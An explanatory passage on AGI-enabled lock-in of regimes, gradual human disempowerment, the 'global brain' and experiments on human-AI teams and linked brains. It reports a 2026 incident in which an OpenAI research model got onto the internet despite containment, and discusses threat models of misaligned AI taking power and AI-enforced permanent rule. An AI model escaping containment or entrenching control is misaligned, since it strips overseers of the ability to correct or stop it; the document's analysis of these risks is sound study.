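Cutting p to a tenth makes influence last about ten times as long, but the influence still eventually fades if p is fixed above zero. If a period is a year, even a p of 0.001 leaves very little influence after 5,000 years.

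The switching might also stop. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. If a society has some fixed chance each year of becoming permanently stable, it almost certainly will eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99% within 5,000.

The importance of a choice then depends on how much of its influence is left when the switching stops. Let q be the chance that the current regime becomes permanent in any year. The influence of today's regime on the permanent one, averaged over the years when that could happen, is q/(1 − (1 − q)(1 − 2p)). With p at 1%, this is about 5% if q is 0.1%, 34% if q is 1%, and 85% if q is 10%. Someone who expects a regime to become permanent soon therefore has reason to care a lot about who is in charge now, even if every past regime has been replaced.

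### How a regime could become permanent

The idea of a permanent regime had little technical support at first. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he called this a weak point in his argument in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. He described his main discussion of it as hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

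In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once AGI exists and costs no more than human labour, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

Their argument starts with storing information. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new problem. An AI that had learned the drafters' views in detail, or a software copy of their brains, could answer questions about that problem. Comparing copies can also keep digital files from decaying. If each copy of a file has an independent 1% chance of a given error before the next check, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. A meteor that hits a computer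 could damage every copy inside it at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

Next, the institution needs agents that act on the stored values. This requires a solution to alignment, though an easier one than today's companies need, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban faster, less reliable rivals. Its agents would still have to learn new facts, and learning might slowly change their values. To prevent this, the institution could reset them often to a tested state. For a hard decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the facts in different orders and let them vote. An institution that feared such change enough could forbid any line of thought that might cause it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

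Last, outsiders may be unable to intervene. Finnveden and colleagues begin with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Its supporters are AI systems that share its goal, so it can't be overthrown by its own army changing sides. If necessary, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Few natural disasters could destroy every copy of it, and it could store enough energy to survive years without sunlight. The main exception would be an alien civilisation, which could be as strong as the institution when they met.

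Finnveden and colleagues consider the parts about storage and outside threats solid, but are less certain about alignment and drift. That seems right. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got onto the internet even though the company was trying to contain it, so present-day systems are far from reliable enough to guard a constitution. The three think failure at this step would more likely end with misaligned AI in power than with a return to ordinary politics.

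The assumption that one state would dominate is just as doubtful. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear whether a state would remain internally stable even if it won a decisive strategic advantage. Its ruling group could quarrel about which values to store before any machine was ready to enforce them.

### MacAskill's case for this century

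MacAskill expects AGI to bring further changes that would slow or stop the turnover of regimes. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values last, but it would no longer do so if people could live indefinitely, in biological bodies or as software. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers could also choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens he had designed to be loyal. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot, for example, could remove his own ability to doubt his religion.

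Other changes would remove sources of disruption. New inventions would no longer upset the world once nothing major was left to invent, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. Several powers could also keep a permanent balance if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems. If so, the first owners could keep their systems indefinitely, and the rule for allocating them would matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

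Finnveden and colleagues cite a historical analysis by Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power for other reasons, such as coups and lost wars, so a longer life would add little to their rule unless AI also protected them from those threats.

A regime doesn't need all these tools at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure forty more. To last indefinitely, the regime must reduce its yearly risk of losing power faster than the stages lengthen. If each stage is twice as long as the one before but still carries a 10% risk, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. If the risk per stage instead halves each time, starting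 from 10%, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of possible futures will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement and rests on his expectation that AGI will arrive and probably cause explosive growth. If AI progress fades for lack of chips, many of the mechanisms he describes will take longer to become possible, and q will stay low.

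### When stability is worth having

All these mechanisms lower p in good and bad regimes alike. They would protect a democracy from a coup as well as a dictatorship from a revolt. Lowering p therefore helps only if people are more likely than not to start in the good regime. If they have a 60% chance of starting there, reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises their chance of being there after 100 periods from 51% to 58%. If they have a 40% chance, the same reduction lowers it from 49% to 42%.

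Stability is more attractive when it favors the good regime, A. If the society leaves A with probability 0.001 and leaves B with probability 0.01, it ends up spending about 91% of its time in A wherever it started. Elections and courts are meant to produce this convergence on the good regime. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But officials in a bad regime usually think they are in the good one, and would use the same protections to keep their regime in place.

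### Values that competition wears down

The opposite worry is that nobody will be able to keep a chosen regime, good or bad. Robin Hanson, Vinge's critic on the Extropians list, stresses variation and selection. In his 1998 model of space settlement, the colonists whose behaviour spreads fastest end up at the frontier, whatever their founders wanted. Hanson also regards drifting values as normal, since human culture has always been flexible enough to express a very wide range of them, and on that view AI speeds up a process that has long been under way.

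The history of farming gives his view some support. Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming should replace hunting, but farming let large groups live close together, and such groups developed stricter hierarchies. Egalitarian ways of life became rare without anyone having to persuade people to stop valuing equality.

Selection can work through small differences in growth. A group that begins with 1% of the world's resources and grows by 3% a year takes about 470 years to overtake a majority that grows by 2% a year. If the majority grows more slowly because it spends part of its income on what it values, such as leisure or the care of animals, those values gradually lose influence, even if nobody abandons them.

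Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people can easily align AI with any goal, an AI with the goal of protecting animals can run a factory as well as one whose only goal is to expand. It can build up resources first and use them to protect animals later, so selection would hardly favor either goal. But this argument fails when pursuing the goal itself takes time. While some settlers consider whether to leave a distant star system alone, less thoughtful settlers may claim it.

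A dominant institution could end this kind of competition by force, and a firm agreement among many powers might also end it. Lock-in would then preserve whatever was in place at the time. If competition continues, selection makes values converge on the fittest ones wherever people start, so early choices fade. The outcome depends on whether someone gains enough power to stop the competition before it wears down the values they want to keep.

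### Losing influence without a decision

People could also lose control without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They say people influence large systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't work without them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, even if it never became suddenly more capable or turned against its makers.

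Firms have to pay workers enough to hire them, and workers spend their wages on what they want. As AI does more of the work, people earn less in wages, and firms have less reason to make what people need. A company that keeps a human manager involved in every decision may also lose to one that doesn't. This can continue even if no owner wants people to become poor.

So far, people have made nearly all songs, arguments and religions, and chosen which to pass on. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would usually run out of followers. AI systems could produce ideas much faster and spread them to each other as well as to people, which would weaken this check. Someone whose closest companion is an AI might also adopt views that spread because they keep users attached to their AIs.

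Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that taxed automated companies and used machines as police could manage without them. Some governments funded by oil already depend little on taxes from their citizens and give those citizens little say. An automated state might still hold elections, but it could ignore the results at less risk.

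Kulveit and colleagues think the three declines could reinforce each other. Companies with more money would have more influence on laws and on what people read, and voters with less income would find it harder to resist. People would lose most of the means of reversing the declines, so the result would be a lock-in that nobody had planned.

One reply is that people could live well without wages if everyone held shares in the whole economy, or if the state taxed AI and paid out the proceeds. But the payments would last only if governments kept protecting the shares or collecting the tax after they no longer needed their citizens.

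Another reply is that honest AI advisers could warn people that an arrangement was about to take away their power, while they still had time to vote it down or go to court. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks why society couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. It also offers a guess that they are ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe than extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI, and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are selfish and often incompetent. The discussion includes no calculation to support the guess. The argument about advice is stronger, but it needs people to act on warnings even when that means giving something up. A leader who gives up an advantage to preserve human influence may lose to one who doesn't, as in the race between companies.

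A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which people can always correct or switch off, would prevent this sort of loss. Another contributor to the discussion thinks the proposed technical work is necessary but insufficient, because nobody knows what to do once it succeeds. Both could be right, since a working off switch keeps a decision reversible in principle, but a town whose hospital, water and food all depend on the same AI may never dare to use the switch.

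Jedlička objects that Kulveit's scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the organised opposition he expects. His objection is a good reason to expect a more turbulent path than the scenario describes. But a strike works while employers need workers, and a tax revolt works while the state needs taxpayers, so early opposition has a much better chance than opposition that waits until most of the damage is visible.

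### Power, values and reversibility

The choice with the most lasting effects is probably who holds power when AI becomes able to enforce rules. A small lead could grow during an intelligence explosion, and whoever had it could decide which values to store and whether anyone may change them. The leaders or party that chose those values might disappear within decades, but the values could remain. MacAskill's example is the American founders, whose ideas have lasted about 250 years in modified form and could last far longer if the United States wrote them into institutions that AI enforced.

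Values written into AI systems could be preserved more precisely than any ruler's intentions, but only while somebody keeps those systems in charge. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so the values in a current chatbot are unlikely to last by themselves, though some may pass to later models it helps train. A constitution for the AI systems that run an army or a police force would be far more likely to last, because those systems could stop people from replacing it.

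Early choices last if they are irreversible, but a single irreversible decision can end a policy of keeping alternatives open. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone permanently closes off the alternatives, the chance that they are still open after a century is about 37%. Keeping them open means preventing that step every year by limiting how much power one group can gain, putting expiry dates on emergency powers, and making sure that people can run essential services without the AI they may want to switch off.

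## Networks of people and machines as a collective mind

People would have less reason to fear depending on machines if they remained a working part of the system that does the thinking. A network collective would require the least of them, because its members communicate by speech, text and screens. Its best-known version is the global brain, the idea that everyone on Earth, together with their software and machines, could work as a single intelligent network.

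The idea is older than the internet. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a constantly updated index of human knowledge, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the planet. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen traces this history in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* and credits the physicist Peter Russell with the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Russell and a later writer noted that the world's population would soon reach about ten billion, which they took to be the number of neurons in a brain, and expected a new level of organisation to appear at that size. Brains in fact have about ten times as many neurons, and Heylighen calls the argument a coarse analogy. He has tried to supply a mechanism instead.

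### How the network would learn

In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen defines a mind as an autonomous system that gathers information about its situation and acts to get what it wants. He describes its knowledge as rules of the form a → b: if a holds, the mind does or concludes b. Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1, which rises when the rule works. In a society, these rules are scattered among billions of people, organisations, documents and programs. None of them has enough rules to solve a large problem alone, so the problem passes from one to the next, and each improves what it can. Heylighen calls this challenge propagation.

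Suppose the refrigerator at a rural clinic gets too warm every night and spoils the vaccines. One cycle might go like this:

1. A nurse posts the problem on a forum for clinic staff. In Heylighen's notation her query is "? → cold all night".
2. An AI model on the forum divides it into possible causes (a worn door seal, a faulty thermostat, an unsteady power supply) and sends each to people or software that have handled similar cases.
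3. A program reads the temperature log and finds that the warming always starts at the same hour. An electrician in another country suspects a voltage drop, and a supplier offers a stabiliser. The nurse installs it, and the refrigerator stays cold.
4. The forum stores the answer and strengthens its link to the electrician. The next clinic with this problem gets the solution in one step.

In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen models the network as a set of weighted links, where a link gains weight whenever sending a problem along it benefits somebody. For example, each success might move the weight a tenth of the way towards 1, and each failure a tenth of the way towards 0. If an electrician solves 80% of the questions she gets, the weight of her link will hover around 0.8, so the network has learned how reliable she is. But if every question goes to whoever has the highest weight, a newcomer who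 starts at 0.5 and would solve 90% may wait a very long time for a first question.

The weights also depend on what counts as a benefit. A platform that counts each click as a success will learn to strengthen links that hold people's attention, whether or not the content is true. The philosopher Schneider (2024) observes in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that social media companies profit by showing people as much emotional material as possible, because it keeps them on the site.

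### Why Heylighen rejects the isolated machine

In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) argues that superhuman intelligence will be distributed over all people and artefacts on the internet, not centralised in one AI system. He expects this network to become so capable within a few decades that he describes it with the traditional attributes of God, including omniscience and perfect benevolence.

If his account of learning is right, an isolated AI would probably do worse, because a mind finds out which of its rules are right by acting on them and seeing what happens. Such an AI could rewrite its own program, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but it would have few new results to learn from, while billions of people try things out every day. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that digital systems become dangerous when they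 are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. The AI researcher Goertzel also expects a global brain, rather than any single artificial general intelligence, to become superintelligent.

Heylighen's argument is a good one against superhuman intelligence arising in an isolated machine, but hardly anyone is building isolated machines. Current models learn from human writing and search the web, and the agents that Chen and colleagues tested ran their own experiments. A machine can therefore have all the connections Heylighen thinks a mind needs, even if no person belongs to the network. His argument shows that a superhuman intelligence would probably be connected to the world, but not that people would be part of that intelligence.

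The human part of the network has its own problem with free riders, who take from it and give nothing back. Heylighen's answer is conformity. When members of a group watch each other closely, the majority imposes its rules on a lone cheat, and groups with cooperative rules outgrow the rest. Yet in the 2026 post *Collective Thinking*, Heylighen blames "collective stupidity" on groups that suppress dissent and settle on a bad idea too early. The pressure that restrains a lone cheat can also silence the one member who is right. A good network would need people to follow shared rules of conduct but judge facts independently, and those used to doing one may find the other difficult.

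### Vinge's group minds

Vinge had thought about this problem on a smaller scale in 1993, when he suggested inventing new "Rules of Order" for the teams he called combination organisms. The usual rules of order set who may speak in a committee and when it must vote. He meant his version to keep pride out of the team's work, and he expected shared databases to be easier to use than in an ordinary committee.

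By 2012 he thought that joining people through networks was the route to the singularity on which progress was most obvious. In a talk that year he treated group minds as new kinds of animal and proposed to classify them by features such as these:

- size, from two members to the seven billion people then alive;
- lifespan, from a few seconds to "forever", by which he meant about ten years;
- origin, either from the top down or from the bottom up;
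- goal, which may be one narrow task or something much broader;
- speed of response, from microseconds to days;
- the reasons members have for taking part, which he saw as a glimpse of future employment;
- government, by a vote, a charismatic leader, a company, another group that pulls the strings, or nobody in particular;
- the harm it does, how fast it recruits, and how an enemy could attack it, for example by infiltration or misinformation.

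A group mind can change from one kind of government to another without looking any different to its members. Vinge even included networks whose members don't know they belong.

He was most hopeful about very large groups with broad goals, which he called populisms. He thought that only a broad, good-natured populism might give people who make things an advantage over people who break them, and he considered Wikipedia's survival remarkable for that reason. He feared a nationalistic populism that would grow beyond the control of the government that had encouraged it. He also argued that digital aides would make the public the most powerful intellectual player from 2013 to 2019. Few people who followed politics in those years would agree, though he had listed misinformation as a weakness.

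### When a network counts as one mind

Some items on Vinge's list are not obviously minds. *Challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*, a critical commentary on Heylighen's work, distinguishes collective intelligence from mere cooperative action, and compares one supposed example of collective intelligence to a house that someone decides to extend. Four reasonable tests for telling the two apart are whether the network does better than any of its members, remembers things as a whole, has goals its members share, and can settle its own conflicts.

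| Test | Wikipedia | A scientific field |
|---|---|---|
| Better than any member | Yes in breadth, though an expert may write a better article alone | Yes, since no one could do all the research |
| Shared memory | Yes, including old versions of each page | Yes, in papers, data and textbooks |
| Joint goals | A neutral encyclopedia, but little else | Some shared questions, but rival careers |
| Settling conflict | Talk pages, administrators and an arbitration committee | New evidence and replication, often slowly |

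Both examples more or less pass, though science can be slow to pass the last test. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists didn't accept that continents move until the 1960s. However, neither example has many desires of its own. Wikipedia is closer to a shared memory than to a whole mind. It doesn't detect a drought and respond to it, for example, and Heylighen himself judges it far from an active, autonomous global brain.

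The first test, whether a group beats its best member, is easier to pass than it looks. If five people each have a 40% chance of solving a puzzle alone, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The group can therefore beat its best member just by recognising a correct answer when someone finds it. A fairer test compares the group with the same number of people who work separately and then pool their results. Real groups often fail this test. In brainstorming experiments since the 1950s, people working apart have usually produced more ideas in total than the same number of people in a room together.

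Heylighen thinks conversation hampers groups because only one person speaks at a time and an early remark can steer everyone. He prefers stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Termites build this way, each adding mud where it finds mud, and Wikipedia's editors do something similar when they respond to a note that a reference is missing. In his Noosphere Lab, about thirty anonymous people edited one online document at the same time, with no leader or plan. They found a discussion paper easier to write than a story, because it split into sections that people could work on separately, while a change to one part of a plot affects the rest. The session had no control group and no measure of quality, so it can't show whether people did better together than they would have apart.

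### Experiments on groups of people

In 2010 Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues published better evidence in *Science*. They tested whether groups have a general intelligence, as individuals seem to. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor. Woolley's team gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained over 40% of the variation. In the first of their two studies, this factor also predicted how well groups of three then played draughts against a computer.

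The factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence, with a correlation of about 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. The finding about talking supports Vinge's idea that better rules of order could make a team more intelligent.

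Other psychologists soon disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking turns didn't help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined earlier data the same year and found little support for a general factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and reported that the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. This team included some of the original researchers, so the dispute isn't over. Organisation probably makes some difference, but the claim that it matters more than talent is much less secure.

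The factor compares groups with other groups, so even the original result shows at most that some groups are consistently better than others, not that a group is smarter than its best member.

### Experiments on people with AI

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone made the stricter comparison for people and AI. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%.

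These examples fit the overall pattern, in which combining people with AI usually helped when the people were better at the task and usually did harm when the AI was better. Tasks that involved creating something gave better results than decisions, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons. The results are dated, because most of the AI systems were far weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, though, adding people would do harm on more and more tasks as AI improves.

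Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested newer AI in a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned them to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a model based on GPT-4. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a second person when the first had AI barely raised the average, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth.

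Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in medical diagnosis when they combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. People and models made different mistakes, so the physicians often had the right answer when the models missed it. The physicians and models answered independently, and a computer combined their answers. In many of the experiments reviewed by Vaccaro's team, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided whether to follow it, which gives people more opportunities to overrule a machine that is right. However, the physicians in Zöller's study worked from written cases, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

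### Whether people stay useful as machines improve

A little statistics explains how such different results can all be correct. Suppose a person and a machine each estimate some quantity, and neither is wrong in one direction more than the other. Let h be the person's typical error (its standard deviation), m the machine's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The combined estimate is most accurate if the person's answer gets a weight of

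m(m − ρh) / (h² + m² − 2ρhm)

and the machine's gets the rest. The person's weight is above zero only while ρ is smaller than m/h. With h fixed at 10 and ρ at 0.2, the results are:

| Machine's error | Best weight for the person | Error with the best weight | Error with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 14% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3% | just under 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 2 | 5.3 |

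When a person and a machine are equally good, combining them cuts the error by almost a quarter. When the machine is twice as good, the person still helps a little, but only if somebody knows how little weight to give them; a plain average is worse than the machine alone. When the machine is five times as good, the person adds nothing. If their errors were independent, the person would always add something, though less as the machine improved. But models that learn from human writing are likely to share some human mistakes.

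Chess went through these stages. Vinge's tournaments for human-computer teams did take place, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won one of them against grandmasters who also had computers. Since then chess programs have become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

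Unlike chess, most of life has no fixed rules or clear winner, so people can still contribute observations and goals after machines have become better at reasoning. The nurse knows her refrigerator is warm because she is standing next to it, and the network is working on the problem only because she wants the vaccines to last. Sensors can take over many of the observations. Goals are harder to replace, because a network that no longer served anyone's wishes would have lost its purpose from a human point of view, even if it kept running.

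Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are confident that people will remain part of the collective. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains, and they expect the next to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents. They compare roles in such a society to those in a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge or jury does, whoever fills the position.

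That comparison could also work against people. If all that matters is whether the role is filled well, a machine can fill it. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents, and two trillion would mean 250 for each person. They also report that some reasoning models rewarded only for correct answers began to produce debates between different points of view, and that encouraging these debates made the models more accurate. This is evidence that debate improves reasoning, but also that a single model can supply every side of a debate.

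Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, doubts that large societies of agents would be so intelligent. Groups can be stupid as well as clever, he argues, and the two might cancel out. He points to the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with numbers. He also warns against trusting promises from people with a stake in the result, and the three researchers he is answering all belong to a team at Google. He admits that his own argument is no more conclusive than theirs, because it also relies on an analogy with human society.

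The large groups of AI agents that appeared in 2026 don't settle the matter either. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in January, and some of its posts read like the manifestos of a new machine culture. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that many of these posts were the work of people who wanted attention. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which part of a network is doing the thinking.

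On present evidence, a network that began as a partnership between people and machines would probably become mostly machine wherever success is easy to measure, and people would last longest where they supply goals, or information that no machine has. Undark (2026) quotes a milder version of this expectation from Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, in which AIs increasingly join human brains as the neurons of a future global brain. Wright's picture doesn't require people to leave, but such a network could also lose a few of them with little effect.

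### What people could decide

By Schneider's definition, anyone who uses a phone to exchange information with a sufficiently intelligent global network is already one of its nodes. She distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one that develops its own goals. Being a node in either kind would by itself give a user little or no say in what it does.

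At present, the owners of a network decide most of this. Schneider describes how a company can link its email, search and documents so closely that people find them hard to avoid. Someone whose colleagues all edit in one service, for example, has to use it too. Governments could make it easier to leave by requiring services to work with their competitors'. Heylighen would go further and put offers, requests and rules in a public database. In *The Global Superorganism*, he predicts that tighter integration will bring more freedom and diversity. Schneider's comparison with the body suggests the opposite, because cells that join an organism lose the freedom to act alone. Which of them is right may depend largely on how easily members can leave.

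Designers can choose what makes a link stronger. A forum could reward answers that people still found correct a month later, instead of answers that got a quick reaction. Designers can also collect people's judgements before showing them the machine's, as in the diagnosis study, and weight each source by its track record. This would keep people's judgements independent and show when they no longer improved the result.

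Some protections have to cover the whole network. Schneider warns that services from different companies may combine into a system that nobody designed, and making each service safe wouldn't make the combination safe. Evans and colleagues suggest using AI systems to check other AI systems. For example, one at a labour department could audit a company's hiring software for bias. People would still have to decide what counts as bias, and be able to act on the audit. Vinge warned in 2012 that losing a network everyone relied on would be a disaster. Heylighen's list of dangers on the way to his utopia includes failures that spread through a tightly connected system and the loss of human skills. Regular practice without the network would help with both, but it would take up people's time.

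Cost also makes human membership hard to protect. A hospital has good reason to keep its physicians in the group as long as they catch mistakes that the models miss. Once physicians no longer catch such mistakes, they make the system slower and perhaps less accurate, and a rival hospital could save money by leaving them out. People would then have to want a human vote as a way of keeping control, whether or not it improves accuracy, and require it at every hospital.

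## Linked brains and emulated minds

A hospital can leave its physicians out of a network fairly easily, because only talk and text connect them to it. People would be harder to leave out if their brains did part of the network's thinking. Implants might let brains exchange signals directly, or people might become software and link their minds inside a computer. Nobody has done either, but experiments and measurements give some idea of how far away they are.

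### How two minds could join

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe a version of the linked-brain route in which two or more minds merge, which they call "coalescence". They imagine an economist who coalesces with a physicist. A problem in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. If the two only talked, the physicist would have to guess which parts of her knowledge were worth explaining, but if they shared the knowledge directly, they could notice the resemblance with little effort.

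The most direct method is to wire one brain to the other in the way that the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres, joins the two halves of a single brain. Surgeons sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy, and experiments suggest that each half may then have its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola expect that a link between two brains would do the reverse and produce one mind with one focus of attention. But if someone later removed the link, neither person might have access to what the other knew. They therefore prefer to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex, which is the brain's folded outer layer. The process would go like this:

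1. Surgeons implant electrodes that connect a person's cortex to a device she carries.
2. The brain and the device learn what each other's signals mean. This probably takes months or years, like learning a difficult skill or recovering from a brain injury.
3. The device takes over some of the brain's work, and perhaps more as the brain ages. She doesn't notice where a particular thought takes place, just as people don't notice now.
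4. She links her device to someone else's. If all devices share a standard format, strangers can connect at once, as strangers can talk if they have learned the same language.

The link could be loose or tight. In a loose link, a teacher might pass some knowledge to a student, or two friends might exchange tastes and images faster than they could describe them. This would be more like very good communication than a collective mind. In a tighter link, people would share all their memories but keep separate trains of thought. A biological brain apparently can't hold several conscious trains of thought at once, because the patterns of activity would interfere, but an exocortex might keep them apart. In the tightest link, only one conscious thinker would remain.

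### What the proposal assumes about the brain

An exocortex would be much easier to design if the whole cortex worked in roughly the same way, because engineers wouldn't have to copy many different methods. Sotala and Valpola point to experiments in which surgeons redirected nerves from the eyes of young animals to the area of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that area developed visual representations. Adults can also learn to perceive images from a grid of electrodes on the tongue.

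In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten famous examples of the brain reorganising itself, including the redirected nerves, and argued that the areas had strengthened abilities they already had instead of acquiring new ones. Sotala and Valpola themselves note that an adult who loses the brain area for colour vision may never see colours again, while a young child probably would. This is a reason for caution, because the users of an exocortex would probably be adults.

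The device would also have to take part in attention. The proposal relies on a theory called biased competition, in which the signals reaching an area of the cortex usually fit several interpretations, and support from other areas helps one of them win. Suppose the signals in a visual area fit a cat better than a dog, by 6 points to 5. If an area for hearing has just registered a bark and adds 3 points to the dog, the dog wins by 8 to 6. Because the areas all influence each other, they tend to settle on the same object, and the person attends to it. An exocortex that followed the same rules would take part if it and the brain had enough connections for each to affect which interpretation wins in the other.

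Even if this is how attention works, it may not explain what unifies a mind. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two people after surgeons had cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres. Both could report objects anywhere in their field of view, by speech or with either hand, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that perception had split but consciousness had not. Many people born without a corpus callosum also seem to have a single mind. If a brain can keep a single mind without these fibres, adding fibres between two brains might not merge their minds.

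Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, provide a rough natural test of linked brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees or feels, yet they have different tastes and sometimes quarrel. The evidence is mostly informal, but it suggests that two brains can share sensations without becoming one person. However, the twins' brains grew together from before birth, and an implant can't reproduce that.

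Last, the proposal works only if knowledge moves from the brain into the device. Memories form with the help of the hippocampus and gradually come to depend more on the cortex. Sotala and Valpola infer from this that the cortex is ready to move memories around. But the hippocampus and the cortex evolved together, so this shift is weak evidence that a memory would move to a chip. A good test would be whether a person kept a skill after the brain area that used to support it stopped working.

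Linking brains also carries medical risks. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum because seizures spread across it, so a similar connection between two people might let one person's seizure spread to the other. Sotala and Valpola say that they pass over most practical details and that nobody knows what kind of merging would leave a mind sane. They make a fair case that coalescence is possible in principle, but they don't show that the necessary learning would happen in a real adult brain.

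### From one bit to 200 million fibres

The best-known experiment with more than two linked brains is BrainNet, which Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues published in 2019. Three people played a simple game like Tetris. Two senders could see a falling block and the gap below it, and had to decide whether to rotate the block. The receiver could see the block but not the gap.

To answer yes or no, a sender looked at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on her scalp detected which rate her brain was following. A magnetic coil then stimulated the back of the receiver's head. The receiver saw an illusory flash of light if the answer was yes and no flash if it was no. The receiver combined the two answers and made a choice as the senders had, by looking at one of the lights. The senders saw the result and could send a correction.

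Five groups chose correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also spoiled one sender's messages in many rounds, and the receivers learned to rely more on the other sender, a small example of a group working out whom to trust. But each message was a single bit, a yes or a no. If errors were equally likely in both directions, 81% accuracy means each choice carried only about 0.3 bits of information about the right answer. The electrodes detected only which light a person was looking at, so a simple hand signal would have worked at least as well.

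Implants inside the skull do much better. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the N1, made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Three paralysed people had used it for over 4,900 hours in total, and the best result for moving a cursor was 8 bits per second. In one person, some threads pulled out of place after surgery, and engineers had to adjust the software to keep the implant working.

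Talking is faster, at about 39 bits per second across the 17 languages that linguists compared in 2019. Implants that turn attempted speech into text come closer to that rate than cursors do. In 2023 two American teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong, while ordinary conversation runs at about 150. In 2025 the company Paradromics claimed over 200 bits per second in sheep, based on how well a computer could tell from brain signals which sounds the animals were hearing. That tests the hardware and doesn't mean that a sheep or a person could send messages at that rate.

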